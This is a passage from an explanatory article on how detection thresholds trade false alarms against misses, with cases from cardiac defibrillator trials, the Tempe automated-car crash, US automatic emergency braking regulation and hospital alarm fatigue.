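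An action that can be stopped quickly can still do lasting harm. A car can release its brakes after half a second, but by then the driver behind may have hit it. Failing to act can also be irreversible, since a patient whose lethal heart rhythm goes untreated dies within minutes. The fact that a defibrillator's shock can't be undone is therefore a reason to wait for better evidence only while waiting does no lasting harm.

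The designer can also give one detector several actions, each with its own threshold. The same detector could switch on the light at 0.2%, start the stimulator at 2% and deliver the shock at 20%. If the stimulation ends the arrhythmia, the patient doesn't need the shock. But in such a **graded response**, the mild action takes time and may make the problem worse. Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, warn that pacing the heart can turn a tolerable arrhythmia into a faster or lethal one.

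### Losing the person who checks

If a clinician must approve each shock, and she stops nine out of ten false shocks and lets through 95% of the needed ones, the best threshold falls from 20% to about 2.6%, because most false detections no longer lead to a shock. This ignores the cost of her time. Together, the detector and the clinician shock 91% of lethal spells and only 4% of harmless ones.

If the clinician leaves and the threshold stays the same, the device shocks 39% of harmless spells. Raising the threshold to 20% cuts this to 8%, but the hit rate drops to 72%. So even with the best possible threshold, removing the clinician makes both kinds of error more common unless the detector improves. This assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which is optimistic. Implanted defibrillators are still worth having because usually no clinician is present when someone collapses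 at home.

The wearable defibrillator, a vest for people at temporary risk, gives the wearer time to cancel a shock by pressing a pair of buttons, which someone who has fainted can't do. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, describe a European registry of 781 wearers, in which the vest correctly shocked ten patients for 13 episodes. Another 22 patients cancelled 47 impending shocks. In 23 of these episodes, the vest had misread fast rhythms from the upper chambers of the heart. The other 24 were real, sustained arrhythmias from the lower chambers, but the wearers had stayed conscious. The registry can't show what would have happened if these wearers had let the shocks go ahead, or if the episodes had continued.

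The buttons prevent a false shock only if the wearer presses them. In *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk*, 26 of 6,043 wearers (0.4%) received false shocks. Thirteen of the false shocks happened because the vest misread the signal and the wearer didn't press the buttons. Noordman and colleagues propose a similar way to cancel shocks from implanted devices, using a phone or smartwatch, but so far it is only an idea. They warn that the alert could distract a driver and that a bystander might cancel a shock the patient needs.

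### How an implanted defibrillator decides

An implanted defibrillator normally acts without human approval. It measures the intervals between heartbeats to detect a rate that stays above a programmed limit for a programmed time. Its two main targets are ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers, and ventricular fibrillation, in which those chambers quiver and stop pumping blood. The usual cause of false shocks is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers that can make the whole heart beat fast without being immediately lethal.

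Rate alone can't separate these rhythms, so most devices run further tests, which *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) explains in detail. Ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly, while a healthy heart speeds up gradually during exercise. Ventricular tachycardia is also fairly regular, unlike atrial fibrillation. Many devices compare the shape of each heartbeat's electrical signal with a stored sample of the patient's normal rhythm. One manufacturer's devices withhold treatment if at least three of the last eight beats match the sample, normally with a similarity score of at least 70%. Lowering the 70% threshold prevents more false shocks but makes the device miss more real arrhythmias.

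Most modern devices also give a graded response. The table shows the settings used for one manufacturer's devices in *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* (Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues, 2022).

| Heart rate, beats per minute | How long it must last | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 150 or more | 20 seconds | Record the episode |
| 195 or more | 12 seconds | Two rounds of pacing, then a shock at full strength |
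| 220 or more | 7 seconds | Pacing while the device charges, then a shock at full strength |

This resembles the thought experiment's light, stimulator and shock. Pacing delivers short bursts of small pulses, slightly faster than the arrhythmia, and can interrupt the arrhythmia without a shock. De Sensi and colleagues cite a trial in which pacing ended about three-quarters of fast ventricular tachycardias. The required detection time shortens as the heart rate rises because a faster rhythm is more likely to be dangerous and leaves less time to act.

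### The MADIT-RIT trial

Doctors used to program these devices to react quickly and at fairly low heart rates, in the belief that any delay would cost lives. The MADIT-RIT trial tested this belief on 1,500 patients who had a high risk of dangerous arrhythmias and had received a defibrillator as a precaution. The investigators randomly assigned each patient to one of three programmings:

- **Conventional:** the device treated rates of 170 beats per minute or more.
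- **High-rate:** the device treated only rates of 200 or more.
- **Delayed:** the device waited 60 seconds before treating a rate between 170 and 199.

The high-rate group therefore had a higher threshold, while the delayed group's devices collected more evidence before acting. The average follow-up was 1.4 years. Compared with conventional programming, the high-rate setting had a hazard ratio of 0.21 for a first false treatment, whether pacing or a shock, so at any given time a patient in that group was about a fifth as likely to receive one. Its hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.45. The death rate in the delayed group was about 45% lower than in the conventional group, though this result was less certain. Patients with the stricter settings did not faint significantly more often. More fainting would be expected if the devices were leaving many serious arrhythmias untreated.

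Correct treatments also became less common. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), this suggests that many of the slower ventricular tachycardias end by themselves. *State of the art of ICD programming* describes an earlier trial in which 34% of fast episodes ended during the roughly 3.3 seconds the device took to charge for a shock.

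Noordman and colleagues therefore add a category, "unnecessary" treatment, for cases where the device identifies the arrhythmia correctly but the patient would have been fine without help. An unnecessary shock counts as a hit in the detector's statistics but does about as much harm as a shock triggered by a false alarm. In the thought experiment, the threshold for delivering a shock would rise from 20% to 30% if a third of the "lethal" rhythms would have stopped unaided, and to 60% if two-thirds would have.

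### Did fewer false shocks save lives?

False shocks may have been killing people, and the new settings may have saved lives by preventing those shocks. In *The Defibrillation Conundrum*, Clementy, Bodin and colleagues (2021) come close to saying that this happened. They cite evidence that shocks injure the heart. In one study of test shocks, hearts that already pumped poorly were pumping even more weakly five minutes later and took four hours to recover. In several trials, patients who received shocks were also more likely to die later.

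But sicker hearts produce more arrhythmias, and therefore more shocks, so this association would exist even if the shocks did no harm. False shocks unrelated to the patient's health provide a better test. Fleeman and Aleong describe a study that followed 1,411 patients for a median of three years. Repeated false shocks caused by atrial fibrillation were associated with a higher risk of death, but false shocks caused by a faulty lead, the wire between the device and the heart, were not. Because a faulty lead doesn't indicate a failing heart, this result supports the view that the shocks were mostly a marker of illness. *Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy* also found no significant effect of false treatment on deaths across its patients, though it had little power to detect differences below five percentage points.

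MADIT-RIT itself gives a further reason to doubt that false treatments explain the extra deaths. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) analysed the trial's 71 deaths with a statistical model that included both each patient's programming and the treatments they had received. The risk of death was 6.3 times higher after correct shocks and 2.6 times higher after false treatment. Patients with conventional programming still had twice the risk of those with the high-rate setting. Without the adjustment for treatments, their risk was about 2.2 times as high, the inverse of the 0.45 hazard ratio. If false treatments explained the extra deaths, adjusting for them should have removed much more of the difference.

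The stricter settings also reduced pacing, which may help explain the benefit. The American College of Cardiology raised the possibility that pacing does harm, but Ruwald and colleagues found no sign of extra risk in patients who had received only correct pacing (hazard ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.36 to 2.88). That interval is too wide to rule harm in or out. Chance may also have exaggerated the benefit, because there were only 71 deaths across the three groups.

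In the ADVANCE III trial of 1,902 patients, a stricter detection rule for implanted defibrillators reduced false shocks without a clear effect on deaths. *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues, 2013) compared devices that needed 18 fast intervals out of 24 with devices that needed 30 out of 40. At 200 beats per minute, the stricter rule adds less than four seconds to detection.

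| Outcome | 18 of 24 intervals | 30 of 40 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All treatments (pacing and shocks) | 67 | 42 |
| First false shock | 11.6 | 5.1 |
| Fainting from an arrhythmia | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Death | 6.3 | 5.5 |

Neither deaths nor fainting differed significantly between the groups, but the trial can't rule out a real increase in fainting, because the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.76 to 3.41. Patients with the longer detection time had fewer hospitalisations, at 42.1 per 100 patient-years instead of 51.7. The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggests that the two trials may differ on deaths because their delays differed. The American College of Cardiology's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017) reports a later analysis of 545 ADVANCE III patients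 with single-chamber devices, which found significantly fewer deaths with long detection. That result deserves some caution because it comes from a subgroup, and the whole trial showed no significant difference in deaths.

If false shocks cause deaths, a better detector should reduce mortality too. In the OPTION trial of 462 patients, some devices used signals from both the upper and lower chambers of the heart to tell rhythms apart, while others used only the lower ones. Kolb, Sturmer and colleagues (2016), in *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks*, report that 4.3% of patients with two-chamber settings received false shocks, compared with 10.3% of the others. Mortality did not differ, but the trial was probably too small to detect a difference. It does show that the choice of threshold matters less with a better detector. With single-chamber settings, 7.6% of patients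 had false shocks at heart rates of 170 beats per minute or more, and 4.5% had them at 200 or more. With two-chamber settings, the figures were 3.9% and 3.6%, so raising the threshold from 170 to 200 would have prevented very few false shocks.

Observational studies differ on whether fewer false treatments are accompanied by fewer deaths. Clementy and colleagues report that devices set to treat only from 220 beats per minute gave about half as many treatments, correct and false, as those set to treat from 200, but mortality was similar. In the Japanese registry described in *Improved outcomes of cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*, a newer group of patients had fewer false treatments than an older one (1.5% against 5.7%) and fewer deaths (13% against 18%), but other parts of their care may also have changed. When Martini and colleagues reprogrammed the devices of 193 patients,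 none received a false treatment, but 4.1% died, compared with 3.5% of an earlier group.

MADIT-RIT and ADVANCE III both recorded a lower death rate with the stricter settings, though the difference was statistically significant only in MADIT-RIT. Neither trial found a significant increase in fainting. Stricter settings therefore seem likely to save some lives and quite unlikely to increase deaths overall. How they save lives is still unclear. The evidence that they do so by reducing harmful therapies is weaker than the evidence that they reduce deaths, although *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming* treats this mechanism as definitively proven.

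MADIT-RIT randomised defibrillator settings and counted deaths, so its result applies directly when programming a defibrillator with one of those settings, whatever the mechanism behind it. The mechanism matters to anyone who wants to raise the threshold further or apply the result to a different device.

### The arrhythmias that a strict setting misses

In an editorial on MADIT-RIT, which Stuart quotes in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty before treating. He accepted "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" in exchange for better overall survival.

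*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (2017) examines ten patients at four institutions whose implanted defibrillators were working but failed to treat ventricular fibrillation in time. Five of them died from it. Fibrillation that went untreated despite recommended programming accounted for 56% of sudden deaths and 11% of all deaths in the study period.

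The problem came partly from the high rate limit and partly from how it interacted with each manufacturer's own rules, such as those that end an episode after a few apparently slow beats or restrict treatment to regular rhythms. Experts had recommended a limit of 185 to 200 beats per minute for all manufacturers, although for some of them this was higher than the rate tested in trials. *Failure to treat life threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias* is a warning against copying a threshold from one detector to another, even when both measure the same thing in the same units.

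Adding another source of evidence can reduce missed detections without lowering the threshold. *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that checks a second electrical signal, recorded across a wider area of the heart, in case the usual one is too weak for the device to count every beat.

Even a very strict limit does not eliminate false actions. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* describes a 58-year-old woman whose defibrillator treated only heart rates of 222 beats per minute or more and required 30 fast intervals. It still misclassified atrial fibrillation as ventricular fibrillation and began charging for a shock. The pacing it delivered while charging happened to end the episode.

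Changing the recommended threshold also doesn't change the devices already implanted. Martini and colleagues cite a national study of patients who had received their defibrillators before MADIT-RIT. Within 20 months of the trial's publication, doctors had reprogrammed 64% of the devices, but only 2% had the high-rate or delayed settings that the trial supported.

### When the action is nearly harmless

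Doctors can set a low detection threshold for responsive brain stimulation in epilepsy because patients usually don't feel the pulses. Surgeons place a small stimulator in the skull and connect it to electrodes in or on the brain. The device records electrical activity and sends a brief pulse when it detects a pattern that doctors have linked to the patient's seizures. Doctors can let it respond hundreds of times a day or more, even though most of the patterns would never have become a seizure.

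A false pulse does little harm, though it uses some battery power, and replacing the battery eventually takes another operation. But a missed pattern may develop into a seizure, and a pulse is more likely to help if it comes early. Waiting ten seconds for better evidence, which makes sense before a shock to the heart, could make the pulse too late to help.

The same logic applies when the defibrillator only records. In the settings used by Martini and colleagues, it starts recording at 150 beats per minute, 70 below the rate in its fastest treatment zone. A needless recording harms nobody, and a doctor can use the recordings to see which arrhythmias stopped by themselves before deciding whether to change the treatment threshold.

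## Waiting for more evidence: the case of automatic braking

In MADIT-RIT, defibrillators in the delayed group monitored a moderately fast heart rhythm for 60 seconds before treating it. An automatic braking system usually has a second or two. Waiting can improve its evidence too, because a phantom obstacle may vanish in the next camera frame, but the car keeps moving while the system waits.

### Strength and duration

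An automatic braking system that checks the road many times a second has one setting for how strong the evidence must be in a single check and another, **persistence**, for how long the evidence must last before the car brakes.

Suppose a detector checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks made when the road is clear. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so on a clear road it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. At 108 km/h, that is one every 30 km.

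Real emergencies are much rarer. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, counts nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019. Americans drove about 5.2 trillion km that year, which makes one such crash per 2.4 million km. A car that braked at every false alarm would brake for nothing about 80,000 times for each crash. (Drivers also avoid many crashes by braking themselves, so the true ratio of false alarms to emergencies is lower, but not by enough to make this detector usable.)

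The car can instead be set to brake only after three detections in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of three false detections in a row is one in a trillion, and the car brakes unnecessarily about once in 3,200 years of driving. The third detection comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and the car travels 6 metres in that time.

Successive errors are correlated, though, because a shadow under a bridge looks much the same a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after each false detection there is a 90% chance that the next look repeats it. The detector still makes 3.6 false detections an hour on average, but they come in runs of about ten, with one run every 2.8 hours. Since 81% of the runs last for at least three looks, the three-look rule prevents only 19% of the false brakings, and the car still travels another 6 metres before braking whenever the obstacle is real. A different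 sensor or viewing angle helps more against a persistent false detection than another look at the same thing.

### Adding up the evidence

Counting consecutive detections also discards information. A score just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it, and a single score below the threshold resets the count to zero.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a better method in the 1940s, the **sequential probability ratio test**. After each look, the system takes the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio (how many times more likely this score is with an obstacle than without one) and adds it to a running total. It declares an obstacle if the total reaches an upper limit and a clear road if it reaches a lower one. Between the limits, it looks again. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the limits are approximately

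upper = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower = ln(β/(1 − α))

With the d′ = 2 camera, a score of x adds 2x − 2 to the total. On average, the total rises by 2 per look when an obstacle is present and falls by 2 when the road is clear. Limits of 9.2 and −4.6 allow one false alarm in 10,000 decisions and one miss in 100. With these limits, the test takes between five and six looks on average to recognise an obstacle and about three to recognise a clear road. A test that fixes the number of looks in advance needs ten for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer looks on average, whether or not an obstacle is present.

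Wald's test assumes that the obstacle is there from the first look or not at all, but a lane may be clear for an hour before someone steps into it. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a version for this problem in which the total never falls below zero, so an hour of clear road can't build up a large negative total that new evidence would have to overcome. The table compares three rules for the d′ = 2 camera at ten looks a second, each set to give about 3.6 false alarms an hour if looks are independent.

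| Rule | Average time to detect an obstacle |
|---|---|
| One look above a strict threshold | 2.3 seconds |
| Three looks in a row above a lower threshold | 0.8 seconds |
| Page's running total | 0.5 seconds |

The rule that acts on a single look is the slowest here because, to keep false alarms down, its threshold has to be so strict that each look has only a 4% chance of detecting a real obstacle. Requiring several looks allows a much lower threshold for each one.

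As the limit in Page's rule rises, the time between false alarms grows exponentially, while the detection delay grows in proportion to the limit. With this camera, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds another 0.12 seconds of delay, or 3.5 metres at 30 metres per second. Going from 3.6 false alarms an hour to one in 1,000 hours raises the average delay from about 0.5 to 0.9 seconds. The base rate has a logarithmic effect, as in the cost formula. If harm grows steadily with delay, the system should wait about 0.12 seconds longer when obstacles become ten times rarer.

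The harm from delayed braking doesn't grow steadily with the delay. A car that can brake at 9 m/s² needs 27 metres to stop from 80 km/h. If it starts braking 0.2 seconds too late, it hits the obstacle at 32 km/h. The same delay does no harm if the detector first detects the obstacle 100 metres away, so requiring persistence is less harmful for a detector with a long range than for one that detects obstacles late.

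### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
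|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path and recognised an emergency |
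| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The human operator took the steering wheel |

The sensors detected something for more than five seconds. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Without those positions it couldn't calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was or continue along the adjacent lane. In Wald's terms, the running total went back to zero with every new label. The labels were uncertain, but whichever one was correct, a moving object was approaching the car's lane.

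When the system did recognise the emergency, it waited one second, because Uber had programmed a delay called "action suppression" for any situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. This worry was reasonable, since Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode over the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed needless braking.

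The delay relied on the operator watching the road, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. The operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the impact. Meanwhile, the car covered about 19 metres.

After the one-second delay, another rule barred the system from using maximum permitted braking if it could only make the collision less severe, not prevent it. The threshold formula doesn't justify this rule, because a slower impact is much less dangerous for a pedestrian. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, but concluded that refusing to brake when a crash was unavoidable made the testing more dangerous.

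Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only slightly. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact but kept to Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63. Uber raised that limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ after the crash. With the higher limit, the same 1.2 seconds of braking would have reduced the speed to about 37 km/h. Together, these precautions against false or violent braking left the system almost unable to respond to a late detection.

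The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided the collision in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Slowing down often gives a pedestrian time to get out of the car's path, even if the car doesn't stop. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic.

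Uber later shortened the suppression period in steps and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h before the crash. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation, the new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The improvement came from better discrimination, which gave the system several seconds to brake normally.

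### What the US standard tests

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) is the US rule on automatic emergency braking for new cars and light trucks. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. The agency cites Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that existing systems cut front-to-rear crashes by about 50% and pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. Existing systems are therefore well worth having despite their false alarms, and the dispute is over how much more to require of them.

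NHTSA (2024), in its response to carmakers' petitions against the rule, says the brakes must work automatically at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the dummy vehicle or the pedestrian mannequin. The pedestrian tests are also run in the dark, because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen then.

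Two further tests check for false activation. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, NHTSA's 2023 proposal for the rule, calls them the steel trench plate test and the pass-through test. In the first, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, which is harmless but reflects radar strongly. In the second, it drives between two stationary vehicles, one on each side of its lane. In both tests, the car drives at 80 km/h and fails if the system adds braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more.

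These tests catch two familiar mistakes, but they can't measure how often a car brakes for nothing. To be 95% confident that false brakings happen less than once per 2.4 million km, a carmaker would need about 7 million km of representative driving without one. In its 2024 rule, NHTSA discussed two alternatives to the track tests, documentation under a process standard and a requirement to store data, but kept the tests. Stored data seem better suited to measuring such a rare event, because millions of cars on the road can cover the necessary distance.

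FMVSS 127 therefore comes close to the reversed Neyman–Pearson rule, with a strict limit on misses and a loose one on false alarms. It does not set the threshold or the persistence. NHTSA removed the word "imminent" from one test requirement to make clear that the timing of braking isn't part of the test. A carmaker can wait for as much evidence as it likes, provided the car stops in time.

Above roughly 55 km/h, the last chance to brake for a stationary obstacle comes before the last chance to steer around it. From 80 km/h, a car braking at 9 m/s² must start at least 1.2 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. A driver can often swerve later than that, because moving over by the width of a car takes about 0.85 seconds at any speed, with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². At these higher speeds, an automatic system that guarantees no contact must sometimes brake while an attentive driver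 is about to steer around the obstacle, and that driver will experience the braking as a false alarm.

### The carmakers' objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (a trade group), Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to relax the standard. NHTSA made some technical corrections but rejected the requests that would have made the tests more lenient.

The petitioners wanted to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass if it avoided contact in, say, five runs out of seven. A car that avoids contact in 80% of runs has an 85% chance of passing a five-in-seven test, but only a 21% chance of avoiding contact in all seven runs. NHTSA replied that passing without repeated attempts was practicable and necessary for safety.

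The Alliance also argued that detectors vary too much for such a strict test. In NHTSA's own research on three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the moment when the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds, which is 1.7 metres at 40 km/h. NHTSA answered that each manufacturer is responsible for the variation between its vehicles and can choose when they brake.

Both sides seem right. A manufacturer can compensate for variable timing by aiming to brake earlier, and the standard doesn't prevent this. But the earlier target has to work for the slowest run, so the average run will brake on weaker evidence than necessary. Reducing the variation would avoid this, but it would require better hardware or more development.

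They also disagreed about whether the tests were achievable. The Alliance pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 research avoided contact at every speed and scenario, and that even it failed some runs under the hardest condition. NHTSA replied that the vehicle cost less than the market average and that nobody had designed it to meet the standard. It added that, in the insurance institute's 70 km/h tests with a stationary vehicle, the share of models that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. The law also allows NHTSA to require technology that manufacturers have not yet developed.

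NHTSA also refused the petitioners' request to fit a switch for turning the braking off. The refusal makes false alarms more important, because a driver who has had several can't disable the system. It also protects pedestrians, who have no say in whether a driver leaves the braking on.

### A later deadline and a request for data

The standard was due to apply from September 2029, but carmakers challenged it in court. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the case has been on hold, and the Department of Transportation told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing a two-year extension.

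The department published the proposal on 24 November 2026. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, attributes the proposed delay to technology that "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Most manufacturers would have until September 2031 to comply, and small ones until September 2032.

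NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking. Judging whether the no-contact tests demand too low a threshold would require these data, and the agency still needs them two and a half years after adopting the rule. The proposal leaves the tests largely unchanged, apart from clarifying speed tolerances and adding procedures to check that the system can detect its own malfunctions.

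Safety campaigners oppose the delay. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the department is speeding up the approval of autonomous vehicles, which also brake automatically. On NHTSA's 2024 estimate of 362 lives saved a year, a two-year delay could lead to just over 700 more deaths, spread over the years the affected cars are on the road. The figure will be lower if many carmakers meet the standard early, and lower still if the extra time prevents crashes caused by false braking. Nobody can calculate how many such crashes it would prevent without the data NHTSA is requesting.

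New cars would still have automatic braking during a delay. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that, under a voluntary commitment from 2016, 20 manufacturers now fit it to nearly all vehicles they sell in the United States weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). But the commitment covers only low-speed performance, and NHTSA notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h, outside the speed range covered by the commitment's tests.

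### Complaints about unexpected braking

Most of the public evidence about false braking comes from drivers' complaints. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after 354 complaints in nine months that the cars had braked suddenly at highway speed while driver-assistance features were on. The agency closed the inquiry, which covered about 695,000 cars, in July 2026. French drivers have also brought a complaint about unexpected braking, which the French press calls *freinage fantôme*, or phantom braking.

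Complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is. NHTSA estimated at the start that the inquiry covered 416,000 cars. If each had driven 1,000 km a month for those nine months, there would have been one complaint per 10 million km or so. If drivers reported only one false braking in 100, the real rate would be one per 100,000 km, or one every eight years for a typical driver. If they reported one in 1,000, it would be one per 10,000 km, or one every ten months, and the closing of the inquiry doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

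The harm also depends on how long the braking lasts. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second brakes at 7 m/s² for a phantom. The driver behind is 30 metres away at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If the first car comes to a complete stop, the second one needs 45 metres of space and runs into it. If the first car releases its brakes after one second, the gap shrinks by only 10.5 metres and they don't touch. (At a distance of 10 metres they still would.)

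A graded response, in which the car brakes gently on early evidence and hard only if the evidence persists, would therefore use the waiting time better than Uber's delay did. The car would lose less stopping distance if the obstacle is real, and the driver behind would get a small warning either way.

### Measuring errors by the braking they would cause

The two measures that Kaul and colleagues published in 2026, needless speed loss for phantoms and peak braking for missed objects, both rest on the braking that an object would call for in each frame. If the object moves at constant speed, that is

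a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

where Δv is how fast the car is closing on the object, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 20 metres per second, with a stationary object 40 metres ahead, the car must brake at 5.9 m/s². If it waits another 0.2 seconds for confirmation, that rises to 6.7 m/s². The same formula therefore gives the cost of persistence when the object is real and the cost of braking when it isn't.

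The speed loss is the average deceleration multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. For missed objects, the researchers use a fuller formula that accounts for the object speeding up or slowing down. The table shows their results for cars in nuScenes, a large set of recorded drives. The first two systems use only lidar, while BEVFusion also uses cameras.

| System | Phantom cars | Total needless speed loss (m/s) | Missed cars | Sum of peak braking for misses (m/s²) |
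|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

CenterPoint produces more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but its phantoms would cause a third less needless braking. Picking the one with fewer false alarms would therefore be the wrong choice if the aim is to protect the driver behind.

BEVFusion has about 90% fewer phantoms than AB3DMOT and 19% more misses. It may be a better detector or merely have a stricter criterion. The study used a score threshold of 0.1 for all three systems, and it notes that this threshold gives each a different balance of errors because the detectors differ in calibration. A fair comparison would adjust the thresholds until every system caught the same share of real cars. Someone would still have to decide how much needless speed loss counts as much as one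 hard emergency stop, which is the cost ratio expressed in other units.

A 0.2-second persistence rule would not have removed any of three phantoms from a single scene. One lasted 12 seconds and called for gentle braking of 1.46 m/s², for a total speed loss of 17.5 m/s. The other two lasted only 1.5 seconds each but called for about 6 m/s², for losses of 9.5 and 8.7 m/s. For comparison, the researchers cite a limit of about 3.5 m/s for false activations in the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP.

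Checking location would have removed at least two of the phantoms. The short-lived ones were on the opposite side of the road or off the road, and the calculation counted them only because it has no map and assumes that any nearby object might move into the car's path. The same assumption inflates the figures for misses. In nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that seemed to require hard braking were not in the test car's path.

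Carmakers couldn't use these measures to control the brakes, because calculating them requires knowing which detections are wrong. They could use them on recorded drives, for example to evaluate the false warnings that general AI models give on driving video. They could also give NHTSA the needless speed loss per 1,000 km, which would be a better measure of the danger to the driver behind than a count of activations.

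## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

When a patient's heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a limit, a bedside monitor sounds an alarm, but someone has to come and treat the patient. A false alarm therefore does most of its harm indirectly, if it makes the nurse slower to answer the next alarm.

The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, classifies alarms by whether they call for action. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, set out the definitions, which date from a 2020 amendment. An alarm is **actionable** if staff ought to intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a decline in the patient's condition. Otherwise it is **nonactionable**. **Alarm fatigue** is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. (The standard's wording for the response is "delayed,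 inadequate, inappropriate, or absent".)

An accurate reading can still trigger a nonactionable alarm. For example, a child's blood oxygen may dip for a few seconds and then recover by itself. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed patients in a children's intensive care unit, where 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were correct but only 13% were actionable. Perfect sensors would have removed about a quarter of these alarms, and 83% of the rest would still have needed no action. Those remaining nonactionable alarms also count as false alarms if the hazard is defined as a patient who needs help.

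### Matching the response to the record

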